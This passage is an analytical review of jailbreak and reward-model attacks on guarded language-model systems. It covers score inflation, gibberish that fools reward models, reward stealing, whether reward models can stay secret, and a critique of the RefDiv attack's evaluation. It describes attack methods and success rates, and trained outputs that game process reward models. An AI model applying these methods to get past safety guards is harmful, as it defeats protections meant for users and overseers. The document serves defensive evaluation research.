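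Incoherent text also gets low scores. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who has a stand-in for the safety reward and steers the language model's word choices against it. The attacker must control decoding, which someone typing into a chat window can't do. Pushing equally hard on every token risks making the text incoherent, so the method pushes hardest on the tokens that affect the reward most and keeps the output close to what the original model would have written. Nasr and colleagues found a related problem with automated attackers, which can learn to do well on their own scoring function without breaking the defence. They recommend using a scoring function that closely matches real success and inspecting what the attacker produces. Someone attacking with $r$ would need the same precautions, because something other than the reward has to confirm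 that the low-scoring answers are harmful.

An attacker can still use $r$ when the reward model is poor. Reducing the reward is the wrong attack against such a model, but score inflation needs the model to be poor. *Fixing the Broken Compass* found that, on reasoning tasks, reward models can also get worse at telling good answers from bad as a system samples more answers, even with no attacker involved.

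### Optimising text is hard even with a known target

Images consist of numbers that an attacker can nudge a little at a time. Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no such thing as changing a word by one percent, and a search has to try whole replacements. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, show how much this can matter. They call a reward misspecified at a prompt when a harmful answer outscores a better, harmless one, and they treat jailbreaking as a search for such prompts. This is score inflation in all but name. Their reward isn't a separate guard, however. It is implicit in the language model's own training:

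$$r(x, y) \propto \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model after safety training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model from before that training. An answer has a high implicit reward if training made it more likely.

The attacker looks for a suffix that shrinks the reward gap between a harmless answer and a harmful one. Searching every possible suffix is impractical, so Xie and colleagues use a beam search to find good ones and then train another model to write more. They had the target's output probabilities throughout training, so they could compute their objective at any point. With ten attempts per request, the method succeeded on 98.1 percent of unseen requests against Vicuna 7B and 10.6 percent against Llama 2 7B. GCG, an older attack that uses the model's gradients, succeeded on 2.1 percent against the same Llama model. These models are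 old and attacks have improved since, but even with a clearly defined objective that they could fully compute, Xie and colleagues failed about nine times out of ten on one of their four targets.

### How well reward models hold up

Three studies from 2026 attack reward models directly. Together they cover attackers with no access, attackers who can query for scores, and attackers who also have gradients.

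*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. Tamber and colleagues turned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into a reward model and took 100 prompts, each with one preferred answer and three rejected ones. Before the attack, every reward model they tested scored the preferred answer above the rejected ones on all 100 prompts. The attacker then edited each rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one. Some attacks used gradients to pick token replacements. Others used only scores, and tried either crude edits, such as typos and repeated words, or word swaps that a second language model suggested. A search could score 256 versions at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions. Tamber and colleagues chose such a large budget because reward models look misleadingly robust under smaller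 ones.

The attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the reward model's scores. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model whose output passes through a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary, so the reward model receives nonsense. The main target was a reward model that ranked first on *RewardBench*'s successor. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight pieces of gibberish with an answer from GPT-5. With the better of two scramblings, the gibberish had a mean score of 43.8, against 17.5 for GPT-5. The high scores depended on the training. Random tokens scored −3.4 on average, and before training the scrambled text beat GPT-5 only about 1 percent of the time.

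In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution and often guide tree searches in mathematics. They used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to competition problems, then added the same tokens to eight held-out flawed solutions. They also trained a small language model, using only the reward model's scores, to write solutions that the reward model would score highly.

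| Access to $r$ | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random tokens (Zhang, Huo and colleagues) | 0% outscored GPT-5 |
| None | An unrelated sentence inserted into a good answer (Tamber and colleagues) | score rose in 2.3% of cases |
| Scores | Crude edits (Tamber and colleagues) | 93.3% of rejected answers outscored the preferred one |
| Scores | Suggested word swaps (Tamber and colleagues) | 99.3% |
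| Scores | Trained gibberish (Zhang, Huo and colleagues) | 97.6% and 100% outscored GPT-5, depending on the scrambling |
| Scores | Trained solutions (Tiwari and colleagues) | Skywork-1.5B: score above 0.8, accuracy no higher than 4%; Qwen-7B: score 1.0, accuracy 0% |
| Gradients | Token swaps (Tamber and colleagues) | 95.3% of rejected answers outscored the preferred one |
| Gradients | 100 added tokens, held-out solutions (Tiwari and colleagues) | Skywork-1.5B: 0.31 to 0.92; Skywork-7B: 0.32 to 0.38; Qwen-7B: 0.29 to 0.25 |

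Attackers gain a lot from access to a reward model's scores, and little more from access to its gradients. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, an attack using suggested word swaps without gradients did slightly better than one using token swaps with gradients, and took about half as many steps. So a company that publishes its reward model's scores shouldn't expect much protection from keeping the weights private. This is also the best evidence for Nahin and colleagues' view, since someone who can query an ordinary reward model can usually find text that it scores far too highly.

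The results of Tiwari and colleagues are less uniform, and with eight solutions on each side they are only suggestive. The gradient attack tripled the scores of the smallest model, barely moved those of a larger model in the same family, and backfired on Qwen-7B. Tiwari and colleagues think it backfired because Qwen-7B scores a solution by its worst step, so raising one step's score tends to lower another's. But when they trained a language model against Qwen-7B's scores, without gradients from the reward model, the score reached its maximum within the first 100 training steps. The language model had learned to say that it would solve the problem step by step and then stop, and a solution with no mathematics contains no wrong step. The gradient attack was more constrained, since it could only add tokens to a fixed solution while the language model could write anything, but resistance to one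 optimiser is still weak evidence of resistance to another.

The smallest model, Skywork-1.5B, failed differently. Training against it raised the average score on new problems from 0.25 to 0.64. When Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.47, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style.

Developers can make these attacks harder. Tamber and colleagues trained their reward model on several kinds of manipulated text at once, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The success rate of crude edits fell from 93.3 to 62.7 percent, and that of gradient-guided swaps fell from 95.3 to 64.7 percent. Suggested word swaps still worked 97.0 percent of the time, but they needed 83 steps on average, up from 49. The training therefore helps against an attacker who can take only a limited number of steps, but helps little against one who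 can take many.

### An attacker who can only write the prompt

All of these attackers control the text that $r$ scores, whereas a chatbot's adversary controls only the prompt and so has a considerably harder task. Gradients can't flow directly from the score to the prompt because the sampling program draws discrete tokens in between. Scores are noisy because the same prompt yields a different pool each time. And if the model refuses every early attempt, a flooding attacker sees nearly the same high scores for every prompt, which give little indication of which changes to the prompt would help.

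Inflating the score through $M$ is harder still. The language model would have to produce a harmful answer that also contains a pattern $r$ overrates. The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found isn't a harmful answer, and at least some of it is fragile. Cutting one of their scrambled texts from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 dropped the average score from above 30 to about 7, well below GPT-5's. The attacker would gain nothing if the language model reproduced only most of such a string. Crude edits are more worrying because they leave the answer mostly readable, but the attacker would still have to get $M$ to make the right typos in the right places.

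The attack depends heavily on what $r$ takes as input. Nahin and colleagues define $r$ as a function of the generated text alone. Xie and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues both write $r(x, y)$, which includes the prompt, and the models in the gibberish study also take the prompt as input. If $r$ takes the prompt, the attacker can add text to its input directly. All candidates share that text, so it helps only if it raises the scores of harmful answers relative to those of safe ones. This is a narrower goal than raising a score, but it doesn't require $M$ to reproduce any text exactly.

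The attack is probably easy against a typical reward model when the attacker controls the answer. None of these studies shows that it is easy when the attacker controls only the prompt. Nahin and colleagues could have settled this for their own systems by running their genetic search with $r$ as the objective.

### What the exclusion gains and what it costs

The case for denying testers access to $r$ is that reward models are easy to replace. Suppose a tester with access to $r$ breaks the hardware chatbot by finding a style of answer that its reward model scores too highly. The company retrains the reward model and the attack stops working, even though the language model and the search haven't changed, so the test only revealed a weakness in one reward model. A prompt that fills the candidate pool with unsafe answers would still work after the retraining, because no reward model could select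 a safe one. If researchers want to find weaknesses that outlast a particular $r$, it makes sense to forbid attacks that depend on one.

Even when the attacker has no access to $r$, the result still depends on it, because $r$ selects the output. This hardly matters for Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, whose ASRs are nearly identical under three reward models, which is good evidence that the weakness lies elsewhere. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the drop from 46.5 to 27.0 percent means that a large part of the reported ASR depends on PairRM. Reporting how often a pool contains no safe candidate would separate the effect of $r$ from other weaknesses more directly. In Best-of-N, that rate doesn't depend on $r$, and researchers with a reliable judge could compute it from candidates they have already generated.

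An attack that uses $r$ can still reveal something about the search. The result of a flooding attack has the same implications whether or not the attacker used $r$ to find the prompt. Even score inflation can be informative if researchers hold the flawed reward model fixed and vary the search. A pattern that misleads $r$ could steer the whole answer in reward-guided beam search but could affect only the final choice in Best-of-N. Comparing the two under the same attack would show how much each depends on a sound $r$.

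The cost of the exclusion is that the ASR isn't a worst-case figure. Researchers commonly use white-box attacks to estimate an upper bound on a system's vulnerability, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), but an ASR measured without $r$ can't serve as one. Extra access never hurts an attacker, so for the same budget

$$\text{ASR}^{*}(M, T) \le \text{ASR}^{*}(M, T, r)$$

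where the star means the best attack possible with the parts listed. The inequality says nothing about the size of the gap, and nobody has measured it for these systems.

A company testing its own chatbot should measure how much access to $r$ helps an attacker. It can run one attack without $r$ and one with it, on the same requests and with the same judge. If the ASR is 5 percent without $r$ and 8 percent with it, keeping $r$ secret adds little protection. If the ASR rises from 5 percent to 60 percent, the chatbot is safe only while the reward model stays secret.

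## Whether the reward model can be kept secret

Cryptographers have a rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist, set out this rule in 1883 when writing about military ciphers. He also held that users should be able to change the key at will. Secrets can leak when an army loses a codebook or a clerk changes sides. The army can replace a stolen key overnight, but designing a new cipher and teaching people to use it takes far longer.

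Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, but they don't say which part of a guarded language model, if any, counts as the key. In the threat model of Nahin and colleagues, $M$ and $T$ seem to be the known design and $r$ the key, but the only reason they give for withholding $r$ is that having it would make the attack trivial.

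### How far a reward model resembles a key

Replacing a reward model can take little compute. nicholasKluge's *ToxicityModel*, a toxicity scorer with 125 million parameters, was trained for 1,000 steps on one graphics processor. The training used 0.10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about as much as a two-kilowatt kettle uses in three minutes. Qiu and colleagues needed more data. They trained their own reward model on 4 million scores for unfinished texts, which they produced with Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's small safety classifier. Their reward model depends on how $M$ splits text into tokens, so a company that switched to a language model with a different tokenizer would have to train a new reward model.

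A company couldn't replace a reward model as easily as a random key, because any key of the right length is as good as any other, but a new reward model may be much worse than the old one. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* lists five reward models and describes them all as trained on the same four datasets. Their accuracy on Anthropic's preference data ranges from 54 to 69 percent, and guessing would get 50. Even deberta-v3-large-v2 and deberta-v3-large differ, at 69 and 56 percent. A company would therefore have to test each replacement before relying on it.

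Changing a key also makes whatever the enemy knew about the old one worthless, but replacing a reward model doesn't if the new one makes the same mistakes. LLM Blender's *PairRM-hf*, a repackaged version of PairRM, lists six training datasets, including all four that OpenAssistant lists for deberta-v3-large-v2. Both models also build on versions of the same language model, DeBERTa. On one of the shared datasets, which is synthetic, all five of OpenAssistant's models pick the better answer more than 99.7 percent of the time. OpenAssistant says this is probably because some surface pattern gives the answer away. If PairRM learned that pattern too, a company that replaced PairRM with deberta-v3-large-v2 would keep the weakness.

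Overlapping data makes shared errors likely but doesn't show how common they are. Suppose an attacker has a list of answer pairs that the old model ranked the wrong way round. If the new model is 69 percent accurate, it will still get about 31 percent of them wrong, even if its errors are unrelated to the old model's. By contrast, the chance that a new random 128-bit key matches the old one is less than one in $10^{38}$.

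### The tests used public reward models

Anyone can download the reward models in the published tests. LLM Blender's *PairRM* is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as a 1.74-gigabyte file under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAssistant's deberta-v3-large-v2 has the same licence and comes with loading code. ToxiGuardRail appears to be ToxicityModel under another name, since the size, number of training steps and both reported accuracies match. Its Apache 2.0 licence is also permissive. Qiu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 1B as a reward model. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* model card gives a command for downloading the original weights, and Qiu and colleagues have released the reward model they trained from them and the training data.

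So Nahin and colleagues withhold $r$ from their attacker, although it was public in their own Best-of-N experiments. This doesn't invalidate their ASRs, because their attack never used $r$. But an attacker targeting the exact system in the paper could have downloaded $r$ more easily than $M$, which is much larger. For these systems, "without access to $r$" is a restriction the researchers set for the attack, and a real attacker wouldn't face it.

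A company could use a public reward model and keep its choice secret, but an attacker would have few candidates to consider. Choosing at random among a thousand public models gives about as much uncertainty as a ten-bit key, which is far too short by cryptographic standards.

The hardware company trained its own reward model, which is better for secrecy, but if it started from a public model, an attacker may be able to use the public version as a rough copy. Qiu and colleagues started from a Llama Guard model, and most of their reward model's predictions were within one point of the original model's scores, on a scale from about −10 to +10. They had trained their model to match those scores, though, so a company that trained the same model on its own labels would presumably get scores further from the original's.

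### What the outputs reveal

Even if the company trains $r$ from scratch, never publishes it and never suffers a leak, the chatbot's replies still carry information about $r$, because $r$ selects them.

For Best-of-N, a short calculation shows how much. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that $M$ alone writes the answer $y$, and let $F(y)$ be the share of $M$'s answers to the same prompt that score below $y$. An answer at the median has $F = 0.5$, and the best possible answer has $F = 1$. The system returns $y$ if $M$ draws it as one of the $N$ candidates and the other $N - 1$ all score lower. For any one position among the candidates, the probability of this is $\pi(y)\,F(y)^{N-1}$. There are $N$ positions, so

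$$\Pr(\text{system returns } y) = N \, F(y)^{N-1} \, \pi(y)$$

The factor $N F^{N-1}$ says how much more or less often an answer appears once the guard is in place. With eight candidates it takes these values:

| Share of $M$'s answers that score lower | Frequency relative to $M$ alone |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.74 | about 1 |
| 0.90 | 3.8 |
| 1.00 | 8 |

The factor increases with $F$, so the frequencies reveal the reward model's whole ranking of the answers to that prompt. They don't reveal the scores, because doubling every score or adding ten to it would leave the outputs unchanged. But Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so the ranking is the part worth protecting.

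Engineering cannot remove this leak without weakening the guard. If the factor were 1 for every answer, the outputs would reveal nothing about $r$, but $r$ would also have no effect on what users see. Adding candidates increases the difference between $M$ and the guarded system, since the top answer's factor is $N$. A good cipher avoids this conflict because it can work without its output revealing anything useful about the key.

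The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The candidates are independent draws, and $r$ gives each answer a fixed score that doesn't depend on the other candidates. PairRM fits this loosely, since it compares answers two at a time.
- Scores are continuous, so there are no ties. Stock refusals strain this assumption because $M$ may produce the same one several times in a pool.
- The observer knows $N$ and how often $M$ alone would give each answer under the same sampling settings and system prompt. A private system prompt spoils the comparison, because it also changes how often $M$ refuses.
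- The observer sees many replies to the same prompt, and the company doesn't change $r$ in the meantime.

The last assumption is the most restrictive in practice. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so nobody could count how often each one appears. An observer can count types of answer instead.

Suppose $M$ refuses a certain request 10 percent of the time. If $r$ ranks refusals above everything else, Best-of-8 will refuse 57 percent of the time ($1 - 0.9^8$). Over a day's forty messages, that is about 23 refusals, against 4 if $r$ ranked the answers at random. One day is enough to show that $r$ favours refusals, but an attacker would have guessed that anyway. It is more valuable to learn which rare harmful answers $r$ overrates, but those take longer to show up. If a type of answer makes up one in a thousand of $M$'s replies and $r$ ranks it highest, the chatbot will return it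 about once every three days, against once every 25 days without the guard, and the attacker would also have to recognise it as a type.

The formula therefore limits how secret $r$ can stay over a long period, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could copy $r$ easily. Reward-guided beam search has no equally simple formula, because the scores also change which partial answers $M$ continues.

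### Inferring other hidden parts

Researchers have recovered simpler hidden settings from outputs alone. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) studied the two usual ways of excluding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling allows only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of $p$. Either rule can be detected because some words that ought to appear never do. When the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers.

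They tested their method for top-k on 100 simulated systems for each of four open models, with $k$ between 1 and 500. Their estimates were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average, depending on the model. For ChatGPT, four prompts and 940 samples gave values of $p$ between 0.74 and 0.86. They settled on the average, 0.81, but could not check it. They conclude that hiding the details of how a system generates text seems infeasible.

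This supports the assumption that the attacker knows $T$, or at least its sampling settings. It is much weaker evidence about $r$, because Ippolito and colleagues estimated a single number, whereas a reward model has a hundred million parameters or more. They tested neither search procedures nor reward models. They also list complications that would make $r$ harder to infer. A service might store and reuse replies, send users to different versions of the system, or change its settings from month to month.

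*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (October 2026) comes closer to $r$. It describes how to learn a substitute for a language model's implicit safety reward from the model's own responses to harmful requests. Xie and colleagues used this kind of reward. In an idealised account, safety training multiplies the model's original probability for each answer by an exponential of that answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. Anyone who can sample from the trained model therefore has evidence about the reward.

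An external $r$ is a separate program that doesn't change the weights of $M$, so an attacker would learn nothing about $r$ by sampling from a private copy of $M$. Only the guarded system's replies carry evidence about $r$, and the company can ration them. Otherwise the two cases are alike, because best-of-N also multiplies the probabilities of $M$ by a factor that rises with the reward, $N F^{N-1}$. Someone could therefore plausibly learn a substitute for an external $r$ in the same way, but the October study didn't try.

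It is also unclear how closely the recovered reward matched the real one. The implicit reward isn't stored anywhere, so there is nothing to compare the substitute with, and the main evidence is that attacks using the substitute worked. One substitute learned from a Llama model also worked on other companies' models. Against Qwen2.5 7B, 46 percent of the AdvBench responses contained no standard refusal, compared with 22 percent for the next-best attack. Perhaps safety training gives different models similar rewards, in which case replacing one reward model with another may change less than a company hopes. Or the substitute may have become a general detector of harmful text, which an attacker could have downloaded instead.

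### Secrecy as a source of delay

Keeping the reward model $r$ secret can be useful even if the secret eventually gets out. Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, but a company can follow the principle and still decline to publish $r$.

Delaying an attacker can help the company a good deal. An attacker who has $r$ can search unobserved on a private machine. Keeping $r$ private forces the attacker to do more of the work where the company can see it. Tamber and colleagues allowed their attacks about 131,000 scored versions of a text. Sending that many to the hardware chatbot at forty messages a day would take nine years. The replies wouldn't include scores, and the company could notice the strange messages and close the account.

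Nasr and colleagues object to defences that only add to the attacker's computing time. That objection doesn't apply directly here, because the attacker is limited by the number of messages they can send to the chatbot, and more graphics processors won't raise that number. More accounts will, and a hundred of them would cut the nine years to 33 days. An attacker may also run most of the search on a public reward model instead of the chatbot, and if an employee leaked the secret reward model, the delay would end for every attacker.

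How long the delay lasts therefore depends mostly on things other than $r$, such as how strictly the company limits accounts and whether anyone reads the logs. Replacing $r$ from time to time would also help, provided the new model has different weaknesses. The company can check this before the switch by counting how many of the attacks that worked against the old reward model still work against the new one. If most of them do, the replacement would do little to slow attackers.

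## A stress test that reduces the variety of candidates

An attacker who knows nothing about $r$ can still try to ensure that none of the candidates it scores is safe. Nahin and colleagues' attack, RefDiv (Reference-Guided Diversity), does this by scoring each trial prompt on how similar and how compliant its candidates are. They conclude that inference-time scaling depends on varied candidates for its safety, and that even a modest loss of variety makes harmful outputs much more likely. The experiments show that the attack works, often better than other attacks, but they give much weaker support for this explanation of why.

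### Two signals that don't need the reward model

RefDiv pools all the candidates for a trial prompt and computes the Shannon entropy of their tokens. If token $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the pool, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The entropy is zero when a single token is repeated throughout, and $k$ bits when $2^k$ tokens are equally common. RefDiv treats low entropy as a lack of variety.

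RefDiv measures compliance by adding a fixed set of affirmative tokens to the pool and computing the entropy again. If the pool already consists of such tokens in similar proportions, the entropy hardly changes, so RefDiv treats a small change as a sign that the candidates are close to compliance.

The search starts by using only the compliance signal, then gradually shifts weight to entropy until it uses only entropy. The order probably matters a good deal, because refusals are short and formulaic. Eight near-identical refusals have very low entropy, so a search that minimised entropy from the start could settle on prompts that the model always refuses.

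The compliance signal is crude, though, because it favours long answers regardless of their content. Suppose the affirmative set has ten different tokens. Adding it to eight copies of a ten-token refusal, with no tokens in common, raises the entropy by 0.5 bits. Adding it to eight 500-token answers with an entropy of 8 bits changes the entropy by only about 0.01 bits, even if those answers contain no affirmative tokens, because ten tokens make little difference to 4,000. This bias may well help the attack, since compliant answers are usually longer than refusals. It would also fit Nahin and colleagues' report that RefDiv's pools had higher entropy in the early rounds than those of the other attacks, since longer texts tend to contain more different tokens.

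### Why a varied pool could protect

Suppose $r$ ranks perfectly. With probability $c$, all $N$ candidates are copies of a single draw, and otherwise they are independent. A single draw is harmful with probability $p$, and if all the candidates are copies of it, $r$ has nothing else to pick. The output is then harmful with probability

$$c\,p + (1-c)\,p^N$$

With $p = 0.5$, $N = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, the failure rate is 0.25, against 0.004 for independent candidates. Even $c = 0.01$ more than doubles the rate, to 0.009. As $N$ grows, the rate falls towards $cp$ instead of zero, so extra candidates stop helping. If the hardware company's chatbot had $c = 0.5$, going from 8 candidates to 800 would leave its failure rate at 0.25.

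Under the formula, the rate of harmful outputs never exceeds $p$, the rate for $M$ alone, so an attack that removes all variety but leaves $p$ unchanged can at most cancel the guard's benefit. If $M$ refuses a request 99 percent of the time, a system with a perfect $r$ gives a harmful output at most 1 percent of the time, however similar the candidates are.

Best-of-N makes a new draw for each candidate, and Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a model's answers to a fixed prompt are independent by construction. They tested this with five sessions of 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, and found a correlation of about 0.0007 after adjusting for problem difficulty. Independent answers can still be very alike, and by their measure a typical set of 256 contained the equivalent of only about 13 different answers. A prompt that nearly always draws the same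 harmful answer from $M$ will also give near-identical candidates, but then its $p$ is close to 1.

So in Best-of-N, $c$ has to describe differences between requests. Suppose that $M$ is completely consistent on a share $c$ of requests, always giving a harmful answer to a fraction $p$ of them and never to the rest. On all other requests, each answer is harmful with probability $p$. The average failure rate over the whole list is again $cp + (1-c)p^N$, and $c$ is now the correlation between two answers to the same request. Bay and Yearick estimate the corresponding correlation for correct answers to maths problems at between 0.41 and 0.61, depending on the model and the benchmark. A value of 0.5 is therefore plausible, although harmfulness may behave differently from correctness.

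For one fixed prompt and a perfect $r$, Best-of-N returns a harmful answer with probability exactly $p^N$, whether the candidates use the same words or completely different ones. Less variety in wording can therefore change this probability only if $r$ makes mistakes.

### What entropy measures

A guard needs candidates that differ in whether they are harmful, which token entropy doesn't measure. If eight harmful answers each describe a different method, they are varied but $r$ has no safe one to select, while eight identical refusals are safe despite having no variety. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of how to train models for use in a search, makes the general point that variety helps a search only if the candidates differ along the axes the search needs.

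The entropy of the pooled tokens may not measure how much the answers differ. Eight copies of an answer made of 64 different tokens give a pool of 64 equally common tokens, which has an entropy of 6 bits. Eight unrelated answers of four tokens each, with no repeated tokens, give 32 equally common tokens and 5 bits, so the identical answers score as more varied than the unrelated ones.

Pooled entropy can fall without the answers becoming more alike, because pooling discards which answer each token came from and because entropy depends on length. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) reports a length-corrected measure alongside entropy to address the dependence on length. A search that minimises pooled entropy can therefore succeed by finding prompts that make each answer shorter or more repetitive.

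*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends better measures of repetition: how far the texts compress, how often long phrases recur, and Self-BLEU, which scores how much each text overlaps with the others. Compression would detect the repetition in the example, since eight copies of an answer compress to little more than the size of one. But these all measure wording, and *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that the usual measures are a poor guide to whether solutions to maths problems take different approaches. Eight rewordings of one dangerous explanation could likewise score as varied.

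### How well RefDiv did

Nahin and colleagues tested RefDiv mainly on four open models and compared it with GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN that builds up a library of jailbreak strategies. These are the ASRs for AutoDAN and RefDiv, with PairRM as the reward model in Best-of-8:

| Model | AutoDAN, Best-of-8 | RefDiv, Best-of-8 | AutoDAN, tree search | RefDiv, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
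| Qwen3 8B | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 | 0.465 | 0.831 | 0.967 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.749 | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.989 |

The other two attacks mostly did worse. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, reached only 0.156 on Gemma under tree search. RefDiv also beat AutoDAN on four more models under Best-of-8. It scored 0.943 to AutoDAN's 0.858 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.819 to 0.703 on Zephyr 7B, with smaller leads on Phi-4-mini and Vicuna 7B.

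On Qwen3 and Mistral, AutoDAN already succeeded almost every time, so RefDiv could not do much better. The difference of 0.001 on Qwen3 is meaningless. Nahin and colleagues report results for the same tree-search configuration on Llama 3.1 8B in two places. The ASRs are 0.831 and 0.846 for AutoDAN, and 0.967 and 0.963 for RefDiv, which suggests that repeating the same experiment can easily change an ASR by a point or so.

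RefDiv's lead of 9.7 points on Llama under Best-of-8 is harder to assess. If AdvBench's 520 requests were independent, the lead would be about three standard errors. But benchmarks often contain families of similar requests, which carry less information than the same number of independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of requests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average family size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. With invented but plausible values of $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 520 requests would count as about 173 independent ones, and the lead would be slightly less than two standard errors. Both attacks faced the same requests, so comparing the results request by request would be more precise. RefDiv also leads on Llama with other reward models, so the lead is probably real.

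The judge is a bigger worry because it only checks for refusal phrases. Late in the search, RefDiv selects for low entropy, and short or repetitive text has low entropy. The search could therefore favor a prompt that made all eight candidates promise to help and then say nothing useful, and the judge could count it as a success. Finding out how often this happened would require checking the content of the outputs.

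### Less variety or more compliance?

To support their explanation, Nahin and colleagues report that entropy fell during RefDiv's search but stayed flat during the other attacks. In successful attacks, entropy ended 2 to 5 percent below its initial value, depending on the model. The correlation between entropy and ASR was −0.84 for Qwen3, −0.72 for Llama, −0.68 for Mistral and −0.61 for Gemma.

The correlations are weak evidence of causation if they come from successive rounds of the search, as seems likely. RefDiv's objective is to lower entropy, so entropy falls as it runs, and an attack that works also succeeds more often as it runs. The round number would also correlate with ASR without causing it.

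The entropy drops are larger than they look, because entropy is a logarithm. Starting from 8 bits, Llama's average drop of 3.9 percent is equivalent to about a fifth fewer equally common tokens. But shorter answers could cause such a drop as easily as more similar ones. AutoDAN reached an ASR of 0.996 on Qwen3 without lowering entropy, so an attack doesn't need low entropy to succeed.

The runs with different numbers of candidates are more revealing. These are the ASRs for Llama 3.1 8B with PairRM:

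| Candidates | AutoDAN | RefDiv |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.357 |
| 8 | 0.368 | 0.465 |
| 16 | 0.365 | 0.473 |

AutoDAN doesn't try to reduce variety. Its ASR was no lower with 16 candidates than with 2, though it should have fallen if a varied pool protected this system. Either $M$'s candidates were nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe on most requests, or PairRM often failed to pick a safe answer when one was available. Both are plausible, given PairRM's poor score on the safety part of *RewardBench*. In either case, the extra candidates weren't providing protection that a loss of variety could remove.

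RefDiv's attack success rate rose with the number of candidates, and Nahin and colleagues conclude that adding candidates is not an effective defence. They may be right, but a larger pool also gives RefDiv more text from which to score each trial prompt. The experiment can't separate the effect of giving the defence more candidates from the effect of giving the attack better information.

Results with other reward models suggest that RefDiv left about as many mixed pools as AutoDAN, and that its lead came from having more requests on which $M$ complied. Replacing PairRM with deberta lowered AutoDAN's ASR on Llama from 0.368 to 0.170 and RefDiv's from 0.465 to 0.270, a drop of about 20 points for each. RefDiv's lead was about 10 points with both reward models, and also with ToxiGuardRail. The choice of reward model affects only mixed pools, so if RefDiv worked by making pools uniform, its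 ASR should have changed less than AutoDAN's. This evidence is rough, because the totals don't show which requests changed.

RefDiv almost certainly raised $p$. Safety-trained models refuse most plain harmful requests, and reducing variety can't raise the failure rate above $p$ unless $r$ tends to score harmful answers higher. An ASR of 0.27 with a reasonably good reward model therefore implies that $M$ alone would have answered RefDiv's prompts harmfully at least about 27 percent of the time. It is an open question whether a loss of variety also contributed to the ASR.

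The simplest control would be to run the same prompts on $M$ without any search, drawing one answer for each. If AutoDAN's prompts produced harmful answers 55 percent of the time and RefDiv's 65 percent, a higher $p$ could account for RefDiv's whole lead. If both produced them 60 percent of the time, the lead would have to come from how the harmful answers were spread over the requests, or from errors in $r$'s scores. In Best-of-N this control takes almost no extra work, since the share of harmful answers among the existing candidates estimates $p$.

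Running the search with each signal alone would also help. Nahin and colleagues didn't do this, but they tried three ways of shifting the weight from compliance to entropy. ASR on Gemma stayed between 0.915 and 0.929, and they conclude that increasing the weight on entropy is what matters. All three versions increase it, so comparing them can't show whether the increase matters. A search that used only the compliance signal might have done just as well.

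One could check whether RefDiv left more pools without a safe answer by following the method Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) used in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5 7B to each of 714 harmful requests and used a classifier to label every answer as safe or harmful. In their system, a safety filter discards some candidates and a reward model chooses among the rest. With the labels, they could divide the failures into those where no safe candidate was left and those where a harmful candidate outscored the safe ones.

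With one candidate, 9.1 percent of outputs were harmful. With 256 candidates, this rose to 13.4 percent under one reward model and fell to 6.8 percent under another. Both reward models were tested with the same filter and candidates, and in both cases only 1.6 percent of outputs came from pools without a safe candidate. The other failures, and the whole difference between the reward models, came from ranking harmful candidates above safe ones. In the repeated-draw formula, a floor of 1.6 percent at $p = 0.091$ corresponds to a $c$ of roughly 0.18. These requests were not produced by adversarial search, so RefDiv's prompts could give quite different figures.

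### Where variety helps and where it hurts

Studies of ordinary accuracy give some evidence that variety helps. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, argue on theoretical grounds that Best-of-N makes fewer errors when the candidates come from varied prompts. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* reports a better-controlled experiment, which compared sets of maths solutions with the same size and expected quality per solution but different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches gave better results with all three models tested.

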